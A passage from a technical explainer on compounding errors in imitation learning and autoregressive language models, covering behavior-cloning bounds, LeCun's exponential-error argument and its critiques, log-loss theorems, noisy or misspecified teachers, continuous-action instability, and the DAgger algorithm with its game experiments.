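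The bound also has a consequence for data collection. To keep the worst-case loss constant over twice as many steps, the error rate has to fall to a quarter of what it was. Liu still teaches it this way in a 2026 robotics course, with the warning that behavior cloning needs an amount of data that grows quadratically. (Later theorems avoid the quadratic growth under certain conditions.)

The harm a mistake does also depends on the task. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) measures this with $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. It is small on a wide empty road and can be close to $H$ beside a cliff. A task with a small $u$ has good *recoverability*. If the student's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself,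 its extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon H$, which grows only linearly in $H$ when $u$ is fixed.

Whose states count matters even when a task is recoverable. ALVINN's task was recoverable, since any competent driver can steer back to the center of a lane, but that would not have helped a network trained without examples of this. DAgger collects such examples by asking the teacher for actions in the states the student reaches.

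Ross and colleagues also describe an example by Kääriäinen that is closer to writing text. A student labels the items in a sequence one at a time, using the previous label as input. In Sokolov's version, all the correct labels are the same, and the student repeats the previous label except for a probability ε of switching. When the previous label comes from the record, as in teacher forcing, the student is wrong with probability ε. When the previous label is the student's own, one switch makes every later label wrong until the student happens to switch again. The expected number of wrong labels is

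$$\frac{H}{2} - \frac{1 - (1 - 2\varepsilon)^{H+1}}{4\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{2}.$$

With ε = 0.001, the student gets about 4.7 labels wrong out of 100 and 17.7 out of 200. In a very long sequence it gets about half wrong, which is no better than guessing, even though its accuracy under teacher forcing is 99.9%.

### LeCun's version for language models

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, applied the same reasoning to language models. As he puts it in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann LeCun*, every new token has some probability of taking the answer out of the set of reasonable answers. If that probability is always ε and the errors are independent, an answer of H tokens stays reasonable with probability

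$$(1 - \varepsilon)^H.$$

LeCun's argument uses the no-recovery student from the table but applies a stricter measure of success, counting whole answers with no mistakes instead of lost steps. At ε = 0.001, 90% of 100-token answers and 82% of 200-token answers contain no mistakes. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calculates that the probability of an answer with no mistakes falls to one half at about 70 tokens when ε is 1%, and at about 700 when it is 0.1%.

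LeCun concludes that models that write one token at a time are fundamentally flawed and that developers should replace them with systems that plan an answer before putting it into words. He still said such models "are doomed" at a New York University seminar in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun Calls Auto Regressive LLMs Doomed at NYU Seminar*. The algebra is correct, but whether it describes real language models depends on four premises. LeCun himself calls one of them, the independence of errors, "a very strong assumption".

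The formula assumes that errors are independent. For a given average error rate, more answers are correct if the errors cluster in a few of them. Suppose one prompt in ten is hard, with a 1% chance of error at every token, and the other nine carry no risk of error. The average error rate is 0.1%, so the formula predicts that half of all 700-token answers will be correct. In fact about 90% are, because all the errors fall in answers to the hard prompts.

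**Equal error rates.** Independence turns out to matter less than it seems, because the rule for multiplying probabilities always gives

$$P(\text{no mistake in } H \text{ tokens}) = \prod_{t=1}^{H} (1 - \varepsilon_t),$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is the chance of a mistake at token $t$ if there has been none so far. For exponential decay, these rates have to stay up as the answer gets longer. Many tokens carry almost no risk. After "Charles", for example, "Darwin" is close to certain. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% error rate, the chance of a correct answer is about 0.004%. If only one token in twenty carries that risk, the chance is about 60%. The decay is still exponential in this second case, only twenty times slower. It would stop being exponential if the risk per token kept falling toward zero, for example because most of the difficult decisions come early.

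The argument leaves out self-correction. A model that has written "Alfred" can still add that the answer is really Charles Darwin. Miranda represents this with two states, on track and off track, and a fixed chance of getting back on track at each step. With an error rate of 0.1% and a 10% chance of return, the probability of being on track levels off at about 99% as the text gets longer. Miranda suggests testing whether this formula or the compounding-error formula better fits the success rates of a language model paired with a *verifier*, a program that checks each step and lets the model try again, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean. The post reports no results from such a test.

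Fridman raised a similar objection in the interview, asking whether the truth might pull a model's answers toward it, since it is presumably well represented in the training data. LeCun disagreed, arguing that developers can train a model on perhaps 80% of the questions people ask, but that the remaining prompts are too numerous for training to cover. His argument concerns unfamiliar prompts, and it doesn't show that a model fails to detect its own error in the middle of an ordinary answer.

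LeCun's argument allows for many good answers, because it refers to a set of them. But estimating ε by comparing a model's tokens with a gold output assumes a single acceptable answer, so every harmless rewording counts as an error. *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs Are Doomed*, a LessWrong page, contains a related argument. If a model's distribution differs at all from that of the original text, the KL divergence between them adds up over the tokens, and almost everything the model writes becomes exponentially less probable than typical original text. Improbable text can still be correct, though. If a student writes "large" slightly more often than its teacher, and "big" slightly less often, a statistician could easily tell its long texts from the teacher's, even though all of them could be correct.

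The phrase "set of reasonable answers" is also ambiguous. On a lenient reading, the set includes every prefix from which a good answer is still possible. Leaving it is then permanent by definition, but "Alfred" doesn't leave it, and ε may be tiny. On a strict reading, the set includes only prefixes without any mistake. In that case ε is larger, but a model that leaves the set can still recover and give the user what they need. The most pessimistic predictions combine the high error rate of the strict reading with the permanence of the lenient one.

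Even where all the premises hold, the formula has an optimistic side. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve it for the length of task that a model can complete with a given success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln (1 - \varepsilon)}$$

Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% increases the length of task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. On a test of single steps, the gain would be only 0.9 percentage points.

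### What happens when models continue their own text

If a language model suffers from exposure bias, it should write worse after its own text than after human text, and the difference should grow as the text gets longer. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019), He, Zhang and colleagues tested both predictions. They had some reason to be skeptical, because methods designed to avoid teacher forcing had often produced text no better than ordinary maximum-likelihood training, and sometimes worse.

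He and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on half of a large collection of Wikipedia text and kept the other half for comparison. The model then continued prefixes from real articles and prefixes it had written itself. They scored the continuations with several automatic measures, including BLEU, which counts the short word sequences that a text shares with reference texts. They then divided the score after human prefixes by the score after the model's own. A ratio above 1 means the continuations were worse after the model's own text, and a ratio that rises with prefix length means the damage accumulates.

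For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the BLEU ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.003, with no upward trend. A measure of diversity rose slightly, from 1.002 to 1.008. The measures might have been too crude to detect damage, so He and colleagues also tried human prefixes with the words in random order. The BLEU ratio was then 1.059 at 20 words and 1.102 at 60, so BLEU could detect a bad prefix. The model still wrote fairly good text after the scrambled prefixes, an ability they call *self-recovery*. They also measured how far the model's next-word predictions were from the right distribution, using another language model as the source of "real" text so that the right distribution was known. On this measure, the model's own prefixes made its predictions only 1% or 2% worse.

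This is good evidence that errors in fluency don't compound, at least over 60 words, but much weaker evidence about correctness. If the model gets a pilot's squadron wrong, it can still write a well-formed and consistent paragraph about the wrong squadron, and BLEU will hardly change. Continuing a Wikipedia article is also more forgiving than a long calculation, since many continuations are acceptable and few of them depend on an exact earlier result.

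Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, studied longer reasoning in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student that had already trained on worked solutions from a larger teacher. They compared the student's next-token distributions when the prefix was its own reasoning and when it was the teacher's. The KL divergence between the two grew steadily with length, which they interpret as exposure bias.

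The measurement does not fully support that interpretation. Two solutions to the same problem tend to differ more as they get longer, even when both are correct, and a model that reads different texts should predict different next tokens. The teacher's predictions also diverged between the two settings. Wang and colleagues treat this as a second bias, in which the student's poor reasoning distorts the teacher's predictions, but a difference in the texts alone would have the same effect.

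Their training method gives somewhat better evidence. The student writes until its reasoning strays too far from what the teacher would plausibly write, and the teacher then continues from the last safe step. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the teacher's correction after it, so the student sees an example of recovery, much as ALVINN did with the shifted images. The method improved results on reasoning tasks by about 3% on average.

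### Errors that lead to more errors

The clearest test of compounding in recent language models uses a task that is easy at every step. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The model doesn't need to plan or to know anything beyond the prompt, so if it fails, it has failed to carry out simple instructions many times in a row.

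They tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, telling them to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a less than 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99%, its chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. LeCun's formula was too optimistic here because the error rate rose as the task went on.

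One wrong total makes every later total wrong, so Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately. If the model's previous total was 50 when it should have been 40, and the next word is worth 7, then 57 counts as a correct update. Accuracy measured this way still fell from turn to turn.

Models might do worse in later turns because the prompt is long or because it contains their own mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers replaced the record of earlier turns with an artificial one and chose how many of its answers were wrong. With an error-free record, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as they added more wrong answers, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. The record was the same length in each comparison, so the errors must have caused the additional decline.

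Larger models could complete many more turns, but they were no less prone to self-conditioning. This makes sense if the effect comes from the training objective, as Sinha and colleagues suggest. A model trained to predict text learns that a page with many mistakes will probably contain more, and a better predictor should learn this more readily. In the classical argument, the student makes mistakes because it has never seen a state like the present one. But a student that has learned that errors follow errors may make them even in a familiar state, while imitating its training text well.

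Past mistakes in the record didn't reduce the accuracy of *thinking models*, which write out their reasoning before they answer. These models could also carry out far more steps within a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, its thinking version, managed more than 100. In the September 2025 tests, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

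If every step had the same independent chance of failure and no mistake could be repaired, a model would need an error rate of about 0.03% per step to complete 2,100 steps half the time. If each step takes several tokens, the error rate per token would have to be even lower, unless the model corrects some of its mistakes.

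## When maximum likelihood escapes compounding errors and when it cannot

The quadratic bound gives the greatest loss that a given error rate per step could cause the student. But developers don't set that rate directly. It results from training on however many demonstrations they collect. Foster and colleagues therefore study how the student's loss depends on the number of demonstrations. They prove that, for training with log loss, this relationship can be entirely independent of the task's length. Their theorem needs several assumptions, and compounding errors return in different forms where these fail.

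### Counting flawed rollouts instead of flawed steps

Maximum-likelihood training fits the distribution of whole outputs, so the theorem measures error on whole rollouts too. It uses the *squared Hellinger distance*,

$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{\tau} \left(\sqrt{P(\tau)} - \sqrt{Q(\tau)}\right)^2,$$

where τ is a full rollout, and $P(\tau)$ and $Q(\tau)$ are its probabilities under the teacher and the student. The distance is 0 when the two distributions agree and 2 when they have no rollout in common. If a teacher always writes "Charles Darwin" and a student does so 99% of the time, it is about 0.01.

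With probability at least 1 − δ, the student that maximum likelihood picks satisfies

$$D_H^2(\text{teacher}, \text{student}) \leq \frac{2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate policies the student could end up with, and δ is the chance of drawing such unrepresentative demonstrations that the guarantee fails. The teacher's policy has to be one of the candidates, which makes the problem realizable. (A neural network has far too many possible settings to count, but similar bounds hold with other measures of how flexible it is.)

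For a deterministic teacher, Foster and colleagues then show that

$$\text{teacher's expected reward} - \text{student's expected reward} \;\leq\; 4R \cdot D_H^2(\text{teacher}, \text{student}),$$

where $R$ is the most reward that a single rollout can earn. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the squared distance is at most 0.034 and the student falls short by at most 13% of $R$. The horizon $H$ appears in neither formula. If the reward is a single mark for a correct final answer, the guarantee is the same for 100 tokens as for 10,000. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then $R = H$ and the loss grows linearly, so a task twice as long needs twice as many demonstrations, not four times as many.

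The proof avoids error amplification by counting trajectories with at least one disagreement instead of counting every disagreement. Suppose the teacher drives while the student notes what it would have done at each moment, and let $p$ be the share of drives on which they disagree at least once. If the student drives instead, $p$ stays the same, because the two drive identically until their first disagreement. The average number of disagreements per drive can change, because a student that has left the teacher's route may disagree at every later step.

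The student loses no reward on a drive without any disagreement, and at most $R$ on a drive with one or more. The reward gap is therefore at most $Rp$. We still need to show that $p$ is small when the Hellinger distance is small, which is easy to check for text. For a given prompt, the student reproduces the teacher's output with probability $1 - p$, so the squared distance is $2 - 2\sqrt{1-p}$, which is never less than $p$.

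The quadratic bound is still correct for any given error rate ε. In the earlier example of a fork and two roads, a student that takes the wrong road on 10% of drives has ε = 0.001 if a drive lasts 100 steps, and ε = 0.0001 if it lasts 1,000. The formula εH² gives losses of 10 and 100 steps, both correct. But every demonstration includes the fork exactly once, so the number of demonstrations needed to reduce that 10% doesn't depend on the length of the road. The loss grows linearly because ε falls as the drive gets longer. Older analyses first bounded ε from the number of demonstrations, then applied the worst-case loss for that ε. Each step can be tight, but a student that fits the demonstrations exactly can't reach both worst cases at once.

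Real training never reaches the exact minimum of the log loss. Foster and colleagues show that their guarantee weakens gradually as the student's loss rises slightly above that minimum, but they measure the excess over a whole demonstration rather than per token. An excess of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.1 over 100 tokens and 1 over 1,000. LeCun's formula assumes that the error rate per token stays fixed as answers get longer, and under that assumption errors do accumulate. Foster and colleagues' theorem gives conditions under which the error rate per token falls as the task gets longer, even with a fixed number of demonstrations.

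A student that can query the teacher does not always do better. Foster and colleagues construct a problem with only two candidate policies, known dynamics and easy recovery from mistakes, in which every method, interactive or not, loses an amount proportional to $H/n$ when each step carries a reward.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on four tasks. For each task, they recorded a trained network's behavior and then trained a second network from scratch to imitate it. Both networks had the same design, so that the second could in principle match the first.

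Foster and colleagues tested the effect of horizon on Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk by controlling its joints, and on the Atari game Beamrider, where the player shoots enemies. Both tasks stay equally difficult when they run longer, so the effect of horizon can be tested separately from difficulty. The researchers varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps and scaled the rewards so that the teacher's average total stayed the same. As the horizon grew, the gap between teacher and student barely changed in Walker2d. It shrank slightly in Beamrider, perhaps because longer demonstrations contain more examples.

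In the text task, a small Transformer had to finish a string of three kinds of brackets by closing them in the right order. The gap did grow with the horizon here, and it grew slightly in a simple driving game. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth in the bracket task to the teacher's policy, which needs a more complex network to remember more open brackets. The theorem allows for this through $|\Pi|$. As evidence, they show that the size of the teacher's weights also increased with length. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from ordinary compounding, because length and difficulty rose together. The clean evidence for horizon independence comes from the experiments with a walking figure and an arcade game.

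The Walker2d runs also support developers' common practice of judging a model by its log loss on held-out data. Held-out log loss closely tracked reward for students trained with log loss, but some students trained with squared error earned very different rewards despite having nearly the same held-out error.

### Separate parameters and random teachers

The guarantee is independent of the horizon only if $\log |\Pi|$ is too. A Transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a longer output doesn't by itself add candidate policies. If a student had a separate policy for each step, with 1,000 candidates each, $\log |\Pi|$ would be 6.9 for one step and 691 for a hundred. The bound would then gain a factor of $H$, and with a reward at every step the loss would again be quadratic in $H$.

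Querying the teacher can help in this case. For a log-loss version of DAgger, Foster and colleagues replace $R$ in the bound with $u$, the reward lost through a single wrong action if the teacher takes over afterwards. With a reward at every step, that changes $H^2$ to $uH$. Most of the older theorems in favor of interactive methods concern students that do not share parameters, whereas nearly all practical systems do.

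A random teacher slows learning for everyone. One disagreement is enough to eliminate a deterministic candidate, but telling a teacher that picks an action 50% of the time from one that picks it 51% of the time takes thousands of observations. Up to constants, the bound on the reward gap becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R \log n \, \log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The first term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. σ² measures how much the teacher's random choices change its expected reward, added up over a rollout. If a teacher alternates between "big" and "large" and the grader scores both the same, σ² is zero and the fast rate returns.

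At worst, σ² equals $R^2$. The number of demonstrations the student needs still doesn't depend on the horizon $H$ if the only reward comes at the end, but with a reward at every step it is again quadratic in $H$. Foster and colleagues prove that interactive methods can't improve on this worst case either. The growth is linear rather than quadratic if no single choice by the teacher has a large effect, for better or worse. Language models usually sample their tokens, so a model trained on another model's outputs normally has a random teacher.

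### A student that cannot match its teacher

Developers often train a small model on the outputs of a much larger one, and a self-driving car may lack information that its human teacher had. In such cases the problem is misspecified, because the student's policy class doesn't contain the teacher's policy. Minimizing log loss can then produce a poor policy even with unlimited data.

Suppose a deterministic teacher writes 100-token outputs and training must choose between two student models. Model A copies the teacher perfectly on 999 prompts out of 1,000, but on the other it gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of only 0.01. Model B gives each of the teacher's tokens a probability of 0.9955 on every prompt. A's average log loss is 0.46 per output and B's is 0.45, so maximum likelihood picks B. Yet A departs from the teacher on about 0.1% of outputs, and B on 36%. With ten-token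 outputs, training would still pick B, but B would depart from the teacher on only 4% of them.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally. They compare the student's squared Hellinger distance from the teacher with the smallest distance that any candidate achieves. With enough data, training with log loss can give a distance up to about $H \log W$ times that minimum, where $W$ is the largest ratio of the teacher's probability for a token to a candidate's (100 in the example). This factor is unbounded if $W$ is. The distance does grow with $H$ in some well-behaved problems, where the best candidate is at distance ε² but minimizing log loss selects one at a distance of order ε²H.

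Other token-by-token objectives have a similar limitation. Rohatgi and colleagues show that every method that chooses the student's policy for one step at a time loses a factor proportional to $H$ on some teacher, even if the method has access to the teacher's exact probabilities and accounts for its own earlier choices. The result covers some interactive methods, such as Forward, which trains the policy for each step on states reached by the policies for earlier steps.

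This theorem identifies a limit on what these objectives can guarantee, but it matters less in practice than it seems to. It concerns students with separate parameters at each step, and in the problem used to prove it, the best candidate is at a distance of only $2^{-H}$. At 50 steps that is about 10⁻¹⁵, and an error 50 times as large would still be negligible. The result about log loss is a better guide to what a developer might encounter. The analysis leaves open whether other interactive methods can avoid the factor.

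The data do contain enough information to avoid it. The ρ-estimator (unrelated to the rollout policy ρ) compares every pair of candidates on whole outputs, using a bounded score so that one terrible output can't outweigh hundreds of good ones. In the example, it would choose A. The chosen model's error stays within a constant factor of the best candidate's at any horizon, but finding that model requires a min-max optimization over pairs of models, which is impractical for large networks.

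A fast substitute that works in every case is also unlikely to exist. Rohatgi and colleagues study simplified language models with fixed features and adjustable weights. They prove that no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to one that grows more slowly than every power of $H$, unless *learning parity with noise*, a problem cryptographers assume is hard, is in fact easy. This doesn't rule out a factor such as $\sqrt{H}$. They also give an algorithm that learns $K$ tokens at a time and reduces the factor to $H/K$, but it works only for a two-token vocabulary, and the computation it needs rises steeply with $K$.

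The hardness proof doesn't apply when training can use the teacher's probabilities, which are often available when one language model trains another. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest mixing a small share of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm. This caps the penalty for any one token, so $W$ no longer matters, although the factor of $H$ remains.

### Knowing what is good without knowing what the teacher would do

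Sometimes a student can't represent the teacher's policy but could easily represent how good each action is. For example, a teacher might choose between "big" and "large" by an intricate rule, though the choice makes no difference to the reader. Copying the rule may take a large network, even though a small one can represent that both words are fine.

Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem to this effect in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a class of functions that contains the teacher's values (the expected reward if the teacher takes over after a given action), but the teacher's policy can be arbitrarily complex. The student observes only what the teacher would do, never rewards or values.

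OVI trains the student one step at a time, fixing each step before learning the next so that changes to the student don't alter the states it is learning from. At each step, the student acts with what it has learned so far, and the teacher supplies its own action in the states the student reaches. The algorithm finds the value function in the class under which the student's choices score worst relative to the teacher's, and adjusts the student to do better under that function. Because the class contains the true values, a student that does well under every function in the class also does well on the actual task.

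The number of queries doesn't depend on the complexity of the teacher's policy, but it can grow quickly with the horizon and the accuracy required. With the total reward held fixed, doubling the horizon multiplies the bound on queries by 32, and halving the allowed error multiplies it by 16.

Viano and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no method can achieve the same from recorded demonstrations alone, because the data needed must grow with the number of states or the complexity of the teacher's policy. A student that aims for equal reward may take different routes from the teacher, and the recordings don't show what to do on those routes. An earlier offline method in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) needs only recordings, but it assumes that the class contains the values of every policy the student tries.

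In simulated control tasks, Viano and colleagues gave the student a narrower network than the teacher's, which had a width of 64 units. Offline methods received 10 demonstrations, and interactive methods received 10 rounds of queries. OVI earned more reward than behavior cloning, DAgger and an offline value-based method, and its lead was largest when the student was much smaller than the teacher. This supports the idea that querying and learning values work best together. However, the control problems were small, and the researchers didn't test the method on a language model in this experiment.

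### A teacher that makes mistakes

The theorem of Foster and colleagues measures the student against the teacher that produced the recordings. If that teacher sometimes slips, a developer would prefer the student to match what it does when it doesn't. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model this with a clean teacher $\pi^*$ whose actions are replaced by noise ν with probability η:

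$$\pi_\eta = (1 - \eta)\,\pi^* + \eta\,\nu$$

The noise also affects what happens next, because the recording continues from the wrong action. Even if the student knows η and ν exactly, and corrects for them in its log loss, the bound for a deterministic clean teacher is, up to a constant,

$$D_H^2(\text{clean teacher}, \text{student}) \lesssim (1 + \eta)\,(1 - \eta)^{-(H+2)}\, \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

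With 10% noise, the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ is about 240 at 50 steps and about 46,500 at 100. At 100 steps, a guarantee that needs 1,000 demonstrations from a noiseless teacher could therefore need about 46 million from a noisy one. With 1% noise, the factor at 100 steps is only 2.8, so it becomes a problem when the teacher typically makes at least one mistake per demonstration.

The exponent arises because long demonstrations are rarely free of noise. At 10% noise, only about one 100-step demonstration in 38,000 has none. In the worst case, nothing after the first slip helps in learning the later steps of the clean route, so almost no recording shows the end of the task done properly. Discarding the flawed demonstrations wouldn't help, because hardly any would be left. Sriraman and colleagues prove that any method learning only from recordings faces this exponential growth in the worst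 case. The harm would be smaller if the teacher noticed its slips and recovered.

With queries, the student can instead choose to stay on a clean prefix and ask the noisy teacher for the next action. Nine in ten answers will be free of noise, however long the prefix is. A bad answer adds one bad label but doesn't affect the rest of the rollout. With the NAIL algorithm, the number of rounds grows with $H^2$ instead of exponentially. If the clean teacher is deterministic and the noise is spread thinly over many actions, another version needs no knowledge of the noise, and its bound doesn't depend on the horizon.

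The first experiment trained small Transformers to add 31 numbers modulo 7 and write down every running total. At each total, the noisy teacher had a 20% chance of writing a random digit. Once it had made an error, it wrote random digits to the end, so only about 0.3% of the demonstrations were fully correct. Behavior cloning learned nothing useful from them, while two practical versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. On clean demonstrations, behavior cloning learned fastest.

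Standard on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher, even though it queries the teacher. It samples the student's tokens at random, whereas NAIL always takes the student's most probable token. When sampling led the student to make a mistake, the teacher entered its error state and its outputs became random. This rule makes the test unusually hard for methods that sample, because a real teacher's outputs could still be useful after a wrong total. In some milder settings, behavior cloning learned faster with a little noise than with clean data, perhaps because the noise exposed the student to more varied states.

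The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. For the noisy teacher, Sriraman and colleagues raised its *temperature*, a setting that evens out the next-token probabilities, from 1 to 4. The teacher's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 0%, and its solutions often turned into random characters. Training with behavior cloning or standard on-policy distillation then lowered the student's accuracy from 9.1% to 0%, while both versions of NAIL raised it above 9.1%.

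With the teacher at temperature 1, all the methods that used queries did much better than behavior cloning, and the best reached about 40%. Added noise can't explain that result. Misspecification is a more likely cause, since the student had about a quarter of the teacher's parameters, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the randomness in the teacher's token sampling.

### Steering angles and other continuous actions

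The proof for log loss counts every rollout in which the student and teacher disagree at all. This makes sense for tokens but not for steering, where turning the wheel 10.01 degrees instead of the teacher's 10.00 counts as a disagreement. Almost every drive would contain one, so the squared Hellinger distance would be at its maximum of 2 and the guarantee would be true but useless. For continuous actions, a useful theory has to account for how large each error is and whether it grows.

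Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, study systems that look safe because the effect of a disturbance dies away exponentially and the teacher acts smoothly and predictably. They prove that even if the student also acts smoothly and predictably, its errors in use can exceed its errors on the teacher's states by a factor that grows exponentially with the horizon. If feedback amplified a deviation by 10% per step, an initial error of a tenth of a millimeter would exceed a centimeter after 50 steps and a meter after 100.

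The student creates this instability itself. The proof uses two possible worlds, each with its own dynamics and teacher, and the demonstrations don't reveal which one the student is in. Each teacher's corrections stabilize its own world but would destabilize the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but wouldn't imitate either teacher. Any smooth student that copies well on the recorded states will make destabilizing corrections in one of the worlds. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than any of the trained policies.

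The result applies to any training method that uses only recordings and produces this kind of policy, so replacing the loss function doesn't help, but changing the form of the policy can. The student can use *action chunking*, planning several actions at once and carrying them out before looking at the state again, or a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Both reduced the errors in the simulation, and chunking worked best. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself can be unstable, no policy or training method can rule out exponential growth in the errors using ordinary demonstrations alone.

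The remaining option is to change the demonstrations. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking is enough when the system is stable without feedback. When it isn't, they add random disturbances while the teacher acts, so that the recordings show how the teacher recovers, as ALVINN's shifted images did. The teacher has to be able to stabilize the system, but it doesn't have to answer queries after training begins.

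Their experiments support this. On a difficult simulated task where a robot hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly increased the success rate. On a simulated running robot, adding noise to the demonstrations worked about as well as methods that return to the teacher repeatedly. On a simulated humanoid, adding noise was more reliable because the other methods sometimes collected data from poor early students.

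Errors grow exponentially in the worst case, but not for every robot. Walker2d also has continuous actions, yet the students Foster and colleagues trained on it did equally well at 50 and 500 steps. These lower bounds don't carry over to language models because text consists of discrete tokens.

| Condition | Result with recorded demonstrations | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic teacher, realizable, shared parameters | Loss falls as 1/n, with no factor of H if the total reward is fixed | More demonstrations |
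| Separate parameters for each step | An extra factor of H | Sharing parameters, or querying the teacher if mistakes are recoverable |
| Random teacher | Loss falls as 1/√n in the worst case | A teacher whose random choices matter little to the reward |
| Misspecified student | Log loss can multiply the best achievable error by a factor that grows with H | A more capable student, or queries if it can represent the teacher's values |
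| Noisy teacher | Demonstrations needed can grow exponentially with H | Queries on prefixes that the student generates without random sampling |
| Continuous actions, stable system | Errors can grow exponentially for smooth, predictable students | Action chunking or more varied demonstrations |
| Continuous actions, possibly unstable system | Errors can grow exponentially for any student | Disturbances during recording |

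## Asking the teacher what to do in the learner's own situations

When a student opens with "Alfred", the gold outputs contain no examples of how to continue, and collecting more of them helps little if the teacher rarely opens that way. The obvious remedy is to let the student act and ask the teacher what it would do in the situations the student reaches.

### The DAgger loop

Ross and colleagues built this idea into DAgger, which wraps a loop around ordinary supervised learning:

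1. The teacher performs the task, and the developer trains a first student on the recording.
2. The student performs the task. The teacher names the action it would take in every state the student visits, but the student's own action decides what happens next.
3. The developer adds these new pairs of states and teacher actions to all the earlier ones and trains a new student on the whole collection.
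4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for some number of rounds, the developer keeps whichever student does best in a validation test.

Students from early rounds make mistakes that lead them into many states a better student would never see. DAgger can therefore let the teacher choose the action in a fraction β of the steps in each rollout, with β shrinking from round to round. The teacher provides the training labels for all steps, including those where the student acts.

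The guarantee comes from *online learning*, the theory of making repeated choices when the data can change after each one. In round $i$, the student's policy $\pi_i$ acts, and its loss $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ measures its disagreement with the teacher in the states it just visited. Any other policy has a loss on those same states too. *Regret* compares the student's average loss with that of the best single policy in hindsight:

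$$\text{regret}_N = \frac{\ell_1(\pi_1) + \cdots + \ell_N(\pi_N)}{N} - \varepsilon_N, \qquad \varepsilon_N = \min_{\pi \in \Pi} \frac{\ell_1(\pi) + \cdots + \ell_N(\pi)}{N}$$

In a no-regret algorithm, this gap goes to zero as the number of rounds $N$ grows. Retraining on all the data so far has that property if the loss is *strongly convex* (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point). The second term, $\varepsilon_N$, is the lowest error that any single available policy can achieve on the teacher's answers from all the rounds. The students' average error, with each student measured in its own states, is then at most $\varepsilon_N$ plus the regret, so at least one student's error is no higher than that.

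Combined with the recoverability bound, this gives an extra cost of at most $u\varepsilon_N H$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$. Here $u$ is the largest extra cost a single wrong action can cause if the teacher takes over afterwards. For a one-minute drive of 1,200 steps, with $\varepsilon_N = 0.001$ and $u = 5$, the first term is 6 lost steps, compared with 1,440 under the quadratic bound at the same error rate.

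Treating $u$ and $\varepsilon_N$ as small is an assumption about the problem. If one wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, $u$ is close to $H$ and the bound is quadratic again. $\varepsilon_N$ covers the states the student reaches as well as the teacher's, so a student with limited capacity may fit the pooled data badly. The theorem also assumes many rollouts per round. With only a few, the general bound requires a number of rounds that grows with $u^2H^2$, and deep networks don't have strongly convex losses anyway. So the theorem explains why the loop should work, but it is a poor guide to how many rounds a developer needs.

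### Karts, Mario and handwriting

In practice, 20 rounds were more than enough. Ross and colleagues first tried DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, on a track floating in space where the kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering, and the student was a linear controller that computed a steering value from a 25-by-19-pixel image five times a second. Each round added one lap of data, or about 1,000 examples.

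Ordinary behavior cloning did not improve with more laps, because the human's laps were similar and contained few recoveries. A student trained with SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from all rounds, still fell off about twice per lap after 20 rounds. DAgger's student almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never after 15.

In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so it never ended up pressed against one. The cloned student sometimes did, and got stuck there. Under DAgger, the student still got stuck in early rounds, but the planner gave the actions for getting out, and later students escaped. The best version let the teacher take control half the time in the second round, a quarter of the time in the third, and so on. It covered an average distance of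 3,030 on stages about 4,250 long. With no teacher control after the first round, the average was 2,980, perhaps because so much of the early data showed Mario stuck in one place.

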